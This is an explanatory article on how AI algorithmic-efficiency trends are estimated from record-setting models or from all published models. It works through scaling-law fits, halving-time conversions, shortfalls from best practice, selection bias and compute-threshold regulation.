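# Measuring AI Efficiency Trends from Record-Setting Models or from All Published Models

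## What an AI efficiency trend measures

An AI efficiency trend is an estimate of how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls from year to year. Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so a later model can often match an earlier one with a fraction of the computation. Researchers usually call this fall algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithmic advances, computing power and data as the inputs that drive the most advanced systems.

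Published estimates of the pace of efficiency gains vary widely. In February 2026, Anson Ho gathered the estimates for language models in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Including error bars, they ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, where 3× a year means that the same performance takes a third of the computation it took a year earlier. Much of that spread comes from limited data, and some comes from whether researchers fit the trend to every published model or only to those that set records.

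### Compute, loss and capability scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A good estimate for a language model needs only two quantities, the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens D (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation that compute is about 6 × N × D. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. When a model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, a technique known as distillation, the count usually leaves out the larger model's compute and so can understate the total compute behind the smaller model.

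Performance must also be measured, and the oldest measure is loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it conveys the same information. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

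Loss makes it possible to compare models across many years, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can fix a software bug or answer a physics question. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure such abilities more directly, but models soon score near the maximum, and the benchmark can then no longer distinguish between strong models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparison even between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of the gap between them, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted this function to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimated a capability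 of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The order was reversed on software engineering alone, so a single overall score can hide differences in specific abilities.

A scaling law is an equation that ties performance to the resources that went into training. The 2024 study starts from this one:

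L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the last shrinks as it gets more training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. More compute lowers the loss, but each further equal reduction takes more compute than the one before.

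Ho and colleagues model a capability score as a linear function of the logarithm of compute: score = k × log(compute) + b. The slope k determines how much the score rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The constant b captures the effect of everything else, mainly algorithms and data. With natural logarithms, if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach any given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

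### A falling requirement, in three units

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. On a chart of score against compute, better methods shift the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the saving. Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to image recognition on the ImageNet dataset in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The word "algorithmic" is a little imprecise, because the definition counts any saving, including from cleaner training text. Ho now suspects that data accounts for most of the saving.

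Some researchers state the rate as a halving time, others as a yearly factor. If the required compute halves every T months, then 12/T halvings fit into a year, and the yearly factor is

2^(12/T)

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models and estimated that T is about eight months, which gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8× a year. Dividing 12 by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor converts it back to a halving time in months, so 10× a year is a halving time of about 3.6 months, and 60× a year is about two months. A third unit is orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which are the easiest for arithmetic because they can be added instead of multiplied. A rate of 2.8× a year is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year.

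Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the growth of training compute in all three units. For frontier language models, that compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is the same as doubling every 5.2 months or growing 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Halving times can make large differences look modest. Shortening the halving time from eight months to four raises the yearly efficiency gain from 2.8× to 8×. Over six years, a gain of 2.8× a year compounds to about 500×, and 10× a year compounds to a million. Ho finds a million-fold gain hard to reconcile with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart whose algorithms do not look very different. His best guess is still around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

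Two rates can also agree after conversion but measure different things. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar, well-known figures: a halving time of eight months, 4× a year (six months) and 3× a year (about seven and a half months). The first two are about training, but the last is about inference, the compute it takes to run a finished model.

Trends measured at "fixed performance" also depend on which level is fixed. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, halving times in image recognition can differ by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy that the researcher picks. The saving can also change with scale. Ho describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it displaced. The transformer's saving was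 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When the saving changes with scale, the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones differs from the compute that new methods save in matching old ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues argue that two innovations whose benefit grows with scale could explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is due to growth in compute. The argument is only suggestive, because it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to models of about 10^23 FLOP. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any rate reported without a performance level and a compute range.

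### The frontier and the shortfall

The compute-performance frontier at a given date is the set of models whose performance no other available model matches or beats with less compute. The following example shows the frontier for six invented models at the end of Year 2.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | On the frontier? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | January, Year 1 | 1 × 10^24 | 50 | No | Dogwood matches it with a quarter of the compute |
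| Birch | June, Year 1 | 4 × 10^24 | 60 | No | Fir matches it with half the compute |
| Cedar | September, Year 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 55 | No | Birch scores higher with less compute |
| Dogwood | January, Year 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 50 | Yes | No other model reaches 50 with so little |
| Elm | July, Year 2 | 2 × 10^25 | 70 | Yes | No other model reaches 70 at all |
| Fir | October, Year 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 60 | Yes | Only Birch and Elm also reach 60, and both used more |

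A record-setting model is one that, at release, reaches a given performance level with less compute than any earlier model. Five of the six models qualify, all except Cedar. Alder and Birch are among the five because they were on the frontier when they were released, although they later lost their places.

The word "frontier" causes some confusion here because people in the field also use it for the most capable models at a given time. Elm is a frontier model in that sense and Dogwood is not, though both are on the compute-performance frontier. The choice of definition affects measurement. Ho and colleagues estimate one rate from the models with the highest capability and a separate one from the models with the highest algorithmic quality, which they represent with the constant b.

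Even this small field has no single rate of efficiency improvement. The compute needed for a score of 50 fell fourfold in the twelve months between Alder and Dogwood. The compute needed for a score of 60 halved in the sixteen months between Birch and Fir, a rate of 1.7× a year.

A model's shortfall is how much more compute it used than the best known practice of its date required for the same performance, measured in logarithms. Cedar scored 55, but Birch had already scored 60 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cedar used at least 1.5 times as much compute as necessary. The true factor is probably larger, because a score of 55 should take less compute than a score of 60. A straight line between Alder and Birch, with compute on a logarithmic scale, puts the best practice for 55 at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Cedar used three times that, a shortfall of 0.48 orders of magnitude.

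### Best practice and typical practice

A trend line fitted to record-setting models is meant to estimate how fast best practice improves, where best practice is the least compute with which anyone could reach a given score using the best methods known at the time. A trend line fitted to all published models describes how fast typical practice improves, where typical practice is the compute that the average published model actually uses to reach that score.

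The shortfall connects them. For any model,

log(compute used) = log(compute that best practice needed) + shortfall

Among models of equal performance, the rate of improvement for typical practice equals the rate for best practice minus the yearly growth of the average shortfall from best practice, all measured in orders of magnitude per year. The two rates are equal only if the average shortfall stays constant.

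The size of the shortfall doesn't affect the slope. If the average developer always uses five times more compute than necessary, the line for typical practice runs above the line for best practice and parallel to it. The slopes differ only when the shortfall changes. Suppose best practice improves by 10× a year, or 1.0 orders of magnitude, while the average shortfall widens from 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. Typical practice then improves by 0.7 orders of magnitude, about 5×. If the shortfall instead narrows from 0.5 to 0.2, typical practice improves by 1.3 orders of magnitude, about 20×, which is faster than best practice.

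The shortfall may not stay constant. Ho has said that one of his own papers implicitly treated all laboratories as having the same software quality at any point in time, an assumption he now calls "clearly false".

### Why the rate matters

Forecasters often multiply the growth of training compute by the efficiency gain to get the growth of what they call effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result. If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 14× a year with an annual efficiency gain of 2.8×, and 50× a year with a gain of 10×. Over three years, effective compute would grow roughly 2,800-fold at the lower rate and 125,000-fold at the higher one.

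The rate matters even more in arguments about whether AI research could speed itself up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. This acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the efficiency rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. His rate is mainly for inference, though he pools it with three estimates from training, so the result applies only partly to training trends.

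Lawmakers have a more practical stake in efficiency trends, because some rules apply only above a set amount of training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that bring extra obligations. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes the effect of better algorithms from evasion. A developer who evades the threshold by cutting compute while keeping the same algorithms ends up with a weaker model, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute everyone needs, even if no one is trying to evade the threshold.

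How long a compute threshold stays meaningful depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold until it became unworkable. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need only 10^22 FLOP in a little over six years at 3× a year, or in about twenty months at 60×. The 3× estimate traces back to the 2024 fit to all published models. The 60× estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fitted trends to record-setting models only, though it also covered later years and more kinds of training.

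Best practice determines when the first developer can reach a given capability below the threshold, while typical practice has more influence on when many developers can. Meanwhile, growing training budgets push more models over the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

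## Fitting a trend to all published models

A whole-sample estimate is a rate fitted to all models in a dataset that meet the inclusion rules, whether or not they set records. The best-known one comes from the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. In December 2025, MIRI still called this study the "canonical paper" on algorithmic progress. The result is now dated. Its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

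### Origins in image recognition

The method comes from computer vision. Hernandez and Brown had measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, and found that it halved every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected to using a single accuracy level, since their own estimate of the halving time fell from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%. Early designs can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but they might never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, which makes algorithms look like the only thing that matters.

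Their alternative was to fit one equation to roughly a hundred published models at all levels of accuracy, taking at most three of the top models from each paper:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. Because the two parts multiply, abundant compute cannot make up for a shortage of training images. Effective compute depends on the date as well as on the amount of computation:

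C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A year of better methods therefore raises C by about as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8, which is a halving time of about 8.1 months. They reported 8.95 months, averaged over bootstrap samples, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4. Bootstrap samples are artificial datasets made by drawing models at random from the original dataset, with repeats. The equation for D also has a yearly term, but they could not distinguish it from zero.

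The equation assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate efficiency level for each year, but they had too few models for that, especially from the early years. They warned readers not to take the constant rate as a finding.

### Which language models went in

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard test texts: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 (both drawn from Wikipedia) and Penn Treebank. They ran the tests themselves for 25 of the models. About 231 models also had a publication date, a parameter count and a training dataset size, all of which the analysis required.

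They then kept at most three models per paper. This removed about 50 more models according to the main text, or about 35 according to an appendix, so the main fit is probably based on somewhat fewer than 231 models.

They also left out several kinds of model altogether:

- models that look up stored text while making predictions (retrieval), or that keep a cache of recent text
- models that someone had compressed or pruned after training
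- distilled models
- models whose design came from an automated architecture search

They expected these models to respond differently to added parameters and data, so one scaling law would not fit them all. As a result, the estimated rate does not include the compute that such techniques saved.

The sample of "all published models" also leaves some out. When a paper presented ten or more models, Ho and colleagues gave priority to those with the lowest perplexity, often the ones in bold in the paper's tables, and they skipped minor variants. The sample therefore leans towards each team's better results. It describes typical practice among models that a team thought worth reporting, which are probably noticeably better than the average training run.

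### A scaling law with a clock in it

The starting point was the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. To bring in algorithmic progress, the study treats each parameter and each token as worth more in later years. A model from year Y behaves as if it had N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is the yearly growth in what a parameter is worth. The same goes for data. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

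L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The coefficients α_param and β_data describe how quickly loss falls with scale, while α_year and β_year describe how quickly it falls over time when scale stays the same.

The equation can take many forms. For example, the three test texts could have separate constants or separate rates of progress, and progress could act on parameters, on data or on both. Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, making 90 candidates. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one language model from the data, fits the equation to the rest and predicts the missing model's loss. The procedure repeats this for every model and averages the squared errors, so an equation that overfits its data scores badly.

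The best candidate had an average squared error of 0.0485. The study instead chose one with an error of 0.0486 because it used two fewer coefficients and gave a single rate for all three texts. This version has separate constants A and B for each text and omits E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. Versions with no time terms had errors of at least 0.063, about 30% higher, which is the best evidence in the study that a model's date carries information beyond its size and training data. The study discarded a version that used total compute in place of N and D because it gave implausible results.

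A smooth exponential is still a simplification. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress. They also tested models in which the rate changed once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the break. Only the 2017 break made a pronounced difference, and they found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

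### From coefficients to a halving time

Suppose a year passes and N stays the same. The parameter term shrinks by a factor of e^(−α_year). To keep the term where it was, a developer could instead cut N until ln N had fallen by α_year/α_param. The matching saving in data is β_year/β_data. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply, and their logarithms add:

yearly saving in ln(compute) = α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data

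The study has two versions, a March 2024 preprint and a revision for the NeurIPS conference later that year. The table shows the results of applying the formula to each version's coefficients.

| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| α_year / α_param | 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06 | −0.001 / 0.083 = −0.01 |
| β_year / β_data | 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 | 0.038 / 0.030 = 1.27 |
| Sum | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Yearly factor | 2.6× | 3.5× |
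| Halving time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Reported median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

The halving time in months is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the sum, times 12. For the preprint, 0.693/0.96 is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Rounding could explain the small gap from the reported 8.4 months, because coefficients rounded to three decimals are consistent with anything from 8.4 to 9.0 months. The reported figure is also the median of 100 bootstrap fits, which need not equal the result from the central coefficients.

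Nearly all of the saving appears on the data side, but this split is unreliable. In the preprint, neither α_year nor β_year is distinguishable from zero on its own. Across the bootstrap samples, one tends to be low when the other is high, and their sum is above zero in about 95% of samples. The data therefore show that models improved, but not whether they made better use of parameters or of text. The equation also cannot separate the effect of cleaner text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text.

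Small denominators also make the result sensitive to estimation error. The standard error of β_data in the preprint is 0.011. With the other coefficients held fixed, lowering β_data from 0.040 to 0.030 shortens the halving time to 6.6 months, and raising it to 0.050 lengthens it to 10.7 months.

### Why the published intervals disagree

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The NeurIPS interval is wider, even though a 90% interval for the same estimate would be narrower, mainly because the two cover different things. The preprint's interval comes from the preferred equation alone, while the NeurIPS interval pools the results of many equations and so includes the uncertainty about which equation is right.

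| Halving time in months | Preprint, 95% | NeurIPS version, 95% | NeurIPS version, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| Several equations pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) |

Two things did change between the versions, as Ho and colleagues explain in an appendix. They went through the data a second time and corrected errors. They also changed the pooling. The preprint pooled the ten best-scoring candidates, which could include one structure several times over with different penalties. The NeurIPS version takes each structure once, with its best penalty, which gives more weight to structures that disagree with the favourites. (One passage there labels the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval. The abstract and an appendix both call it 90%, which fits the wider 95% range in the table.)

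The "eight months" figure has a different basis in each version of the paper. In the preprint, it is close to the preferred equation's 8.4 months. In the NeurIPS version, it is the pooled estimate of 7.5 months, rounded up; the preferred equation there gives 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year. The summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's website gives the older range of 5 to 14 months.

Converted to yearly factors, the pooled 90% interval runs from about 1.4× to 130×. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast end but report it for transparency. The popular figure of 3× a year is the middle of this range, and quoting it without the range claims more than the study did.

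### What happens to wasted compute

Many of the models in the sample used more compute than they needed. This does not bias the estimated rate of efficiency improvement as long as the average shortfall in efficiency stays constant over time.

The study chooses its coefficients by minimising squared errors, as ordinary least squares does. A least-squares line estimates a conditional average, here the average loss of models with a given date and given inputs. To see what this does to the shortfall, take a simplified law for best practice with a single input, compute C:

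ln L = a − k ln C − gY

The rate of progress is g/k. Now take a model with a shortfall of s, measured in natural logarithms, so that it used e^s times more compute than necessary. It reaches only the loss that best practice would get from C/e^s:

ln L = (a + ks) − k ln C − gY

If s averages the same in every year, it only raises the intercept. The line then gives a worse loss for the same compute, but k, g and their ratio don't change. The same is true of the two-term equation, because a constant waste of parameters or data only makes A or B larger.

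The shortfall must not only have a steady average but also be unrelated to scale among models of the same date, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. We have reason to expect a relation, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The relation could be positive or negative. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, or a company with better algorithms may not bother to scale up because it is already ahead.

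The same algebra indicates how large the error can be. Suppose the true rate is 2.7× a year, the typical model's compute grows fivefold a year, and a model with ten times the usual compute for its date has a shortfall 0.1 orders of magnitude larger than usual. The fit then underestimates how useful compute is, attributing the difference to time, and gives a rate of 3.6×. If that model's shortfall is instead 0.1 orders of magnitude smaller than usual, the fit gives 2.1×. Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when better algorithms went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

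Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and so avoid this bias, also hint at its direction. They put β_data at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means that the study overstates progress in the use of data ninefold, which would bring the preprint's 0.90 down to about 0.10. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. One, suggested by Ho and colleagues, is that about 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which it is hard to tell a steep scaling law from a shallow one. A ninefold error is also hard to reconcile with their direct comparisons of later models with GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Gopher, which involve no such coefficient and gave halving times of 6 to 15 months. Some bias seems likely, in one direction or the other, but its size is unknown.

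### Several models from one paper

Models from the same paper usually share code, training text and the team's methods, so if one does better than the equation predicts, the others probably will too. If the fit treats them as independent evidence, its uncertainty interval will be too narrow, and a team that publishes many models will have too much influence on the trend. For example, one paper, on Meta's OPT models, supplied 14 models.

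The cap of three models per paper is a crude remedy. As a check, Ho and colleagues included all the models and estimated the correlation directly. They assumed that the errors of any two models from the same paper had a correlation of ρ and that errors from different papers were independent, then searched for the values of ρ and the coefficients that made the observed data most likely. To calculate the interval, they drew whole papers at random instead of single models.

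The correlation was about 0.45, and the halving time was 8.1 months (95% interval 2.9 to 13.8), very close to the 8.4 months from the capped sample. The estimates differ more in the NeurIPS version, where the same check gives 4.5 months against 6.1, though the intervals overlap heavily.

Ho and colleagues describe this correlation as not very strong, but it matters for large families of models. For estimating an average, n observations with pairwise correlation ρ give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.45, the 14 OPT models are equivalent to about two independent models. They are still useful for estimating the effect of scale, because whatever the team did well or badly cancels out in comparisons between OPT models.

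### The case for using every model

The simplest argument for fitting a trend to all published models is sample size. When Ho and colleagues fitted their equation only to models that were not transformers, they lost about half of the data. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative value would mean that models were getting less efficient. If halving the sample leaves the estimate this uncertain, the much smaller sample of record-setting models cannot support such a detailed equation.

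A wide spread of compute matters just as much. Separating the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger models requires models of different sizes from the same year and models of similar size from different years. Flagship models alone make this difficult because they tend to get bigger and better designed at the same time. The 2024 sample spans more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a modest academic model from 2022 helps to estimate the trend even though it set no record. Ho and colleagues still list the overlap between scaling and algorithmic improvement among their limitations.

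Some designs work well only at large scale, which Erdil and Besiroglu give as another reason to use published models instead of retraining old and new designs at one common size. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision transformer did poorly when given no more compute than a convolutional network from 1989. Published models are more likely to have been trained at a scale that suits their design.

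A trend fitted to a large sample should also depend less on any single point. One misreported parameter count will usually matter little among some 200 models, but among a dozen it can determine the slope. Data errors can still affect a large sample's result. The preferred equation was the same in both versions of the study, so its median halving time presumably fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months mostly because the data were corrected. A larger sample also doesn't fix a questionable definition. The preprint's halving time falls from 8.4 to 3.5 months if training data is measured by every token the model saw, including repeats, instead of by the size of the dataset, and to 5.7 months if repeats are counted at a discount.

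Neither version reports a quantile regression or a fit restricted to record-setting models. The appendices vary how they treat vocabulary, repeated data, irreducible loss and same-paper correlation, but each fit still estimates an average. The study therefore does not show whether best practice improved at the same rate as the typical published model.

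## Why published models use more compute than necessary

A trend fitted to all published models gives the right rate of improvement in best practice as long as the models' average shortfall from best practice stays the same from year to year and doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Whether that holds depends on what causes the shortfall.

Language models differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from training compute, release period and developer, then converted the part of each model's score that the regression didn't explain into a compute factor. Among models from ten major developers, the one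 at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as the one at the 10th. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of four. This spread excludes differences between developers, which reach a factor of about 61 between Microsoft and the group of small developers.

The leftover includes errors in the compute estimates and the effect of fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) that happens to suit the test, so not all of it is wasted compute. On MATH Level 5, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186× instead of 41×, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

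### Poorly tuned training runs

Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Others control regularisation, which limits how much the model memorises its training text. Bad settings raise the loss without lowering the compute. Finding good settings takes many trial runs, which academic groups often can't afford.

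*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) measured the effect of better tuning on older designs. It used Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two of the three test texts in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. An automated tuner searched over six or seven hyperparameters, which took about 1,500 trials for one model.

One of the designs was the recurrent highway network, a newer rival to the LSTM. The published version had 24 million parameters and a perplexity of 65.4 on Penn Treebank. The retuned version reached a better perplexity of 63.5 with 10 million parameters. Both were trained on the same text, so by the 6 × N × D formula the published model used at least 2.4 times as much compute as necessary, or 0.38 orders of magnitude more. The plain LSTM, which the newer designs had supposedly overtaken, outperformed all of them on both texts.

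Some of the gains in these experiments come from techniques rather than tuning. A 10-million-parameter LSTM from 2014 had a perplexity of 82.7 on Penn Treebank, compared with 59.6 for the retuned model. But the 2014 model used separate tables of word representations for input and output, while the retuned model shared one table. When Melis and colleagues removed the sharing from the retuned model, its perplexity rose to 65.2. A 2014 model did not fall short by lacking a technique that nobody had published yet.

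WikiText-2 gives a cleaner comparison. Earlier papers had reused settings tuned for Penn Treebank, so Melis and colleagues ran a one-layer LSTM with those settings and again with settings tuned for WikiText-2. Tuning for WikiText-2 lowered perplexity from 83.2 to 69.1 with 10 million parameters, and from 76.3 to 65.9 with 24 million. The smaller model therefore beat the larger one when only the smaller was tuned for WikiText-2. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, because retraining the same model with a different random start changed perplexity by only about half a point.

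The usual compute figure covers only the final training run, not the 1,500 search trials. A team that skips the search may well use less compute in total, but its published model will have a larger shortfall.

Newer models have similar problems. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had claimed that rivals to AdamW, the standard optimizer, train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer with the same care, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change did. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

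The larger claims came partly from weak baselines. Several papers from 2024 and 2025 took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast. A team that followed the recipe at this size could therefore lose up to 0.3 orders of magnitude in training efficiency from that setting alone.

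Weak baselines can also make progress look faster than it is. Retuning helped the recurrent highway network much less than the LSTM, probably because the highway network's inventors had tuned it heavily while developing it. When a well-tuned new design replaces a poorly tuned old one, part of the measured gain comes from better tuning, which could have improved the old design too.

### Too many parameters or too little text

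Training can also waste compute when a model is too large or too small for the amount of training text. Once either the parameter term or the data term of the scaling law is small, using more compute to shrink it further barely lowers the loss. In the 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter.

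In the 2024 study's data, the ratio of parameters to tokens spans more than five orders of magnitude, but this range overstates how often researchers chose a poor ratio. Early researchers often trained only on the text that came with the benchmark. For Penn Treebank, that is about a million words, so a model with 24 million parameters had far more parameters than tokens regardless of its design. The study also counts each token once, no matter how many times the model trained on it.

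Large developers erred in the same direction for a different reason. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how they increased model size aggressively as compute became available. Until 2022, a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supported this. GPT-3 had about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Google's PaLM had 1.44. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla balance would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM.

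GPT-3's balance of model size and training data doesn't count as a shortfall, because it was close to the best known practice in 2020. The same balance would count as one in a model designed a year after Chinchilla. A published discovery therefore immediately widens the gap between the best known practice and what most developers do, and the gap narrows as they adopt it.

The 2024 study also tried an equation that ignores the balance altogether. This compute-only model replaces N and D with total compute C:

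L = γ + (A/C^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀))

Here γ is a constant and the yearly saving in ln(compute) is α_year/α. The estimate of α was 0.004, so doubling compute would lower the reducible part of the loss by about 0.3%. When compute appears to have so little effect, even slow improvement over time looks like an enormous saving. The model gave halving times of roughly one to five months, or savings of between 5× and 4,000× a year.

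Ho and colleagues rejected these results because the equation has two flaws. It gives a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens the same loss as one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. It also has the wrong shape. If α = β and A = B, the two terms of the ordinary scaling law add up to A(N^α + D^α)/(ND)^α. The numerator grows with scale, so the loss falls more slowly than (ND)^-α, and a compute-only fit can approximate this only with a smaller exponent.

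These flaws don't seem enough to explain how badly the compute-only model did. Its average squared error on held-out models was 0.72, against about 0.05 for the main candidates. The preferred equation's R² of about 0.91 implies that the losses in the sample have a variance of about 0.54, so predicting the average loss for every model would have given a smaller error than the compute-only model did. Something probably went wrong in the fitting as well. The halving times of one to five months show what can happen when the estimated effect of compute collapses, but they are weak evidence of how much poor balance biases a trend. Mertens and colleagues also used total compute, for more recent models, and got a plausible effect.

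### Inefficiency on purpose

A model trained with more compute than necessary can still cost less overall. Training happens once, but the developer pays to run the model every time someone uses it, and the cost per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The developer of a popular model may therefore save money by making it smaller and training it on more text.

The scaling law shows how much extra training this takes. Suppose α and β are both 0.3, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues found. At the best balance, the parameter term and the data term are then equal. Shrinking the model by a factor of r multiplies the parameter term by r^0.3, and the developer has to add enough text to shrink the data term by the same amount. The extra training compute needed to keep the loss the same is

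(2 − r^0.3)^(−1/0.3) / r

| Parameters, relative to the best balance | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 1/2 | 2.4× | 4.8× | 1.2× |
| 1/3 | 5.2× | 16× | 1.7× |
| 1/4 | 11× | 45× | 2.8× |

Halving the size of the model takes only 20% more training compute. At a quarter of the size, training compute nearly triples, a shortfall in training efficiency of 0.45 orders of magnitude, but the model uses a quarter as much compute for every token it produces. Wen and colleagues note that developers use anything from the Chinchilla ratio to more than 50 times that ratio, so the last row is within the normal range.

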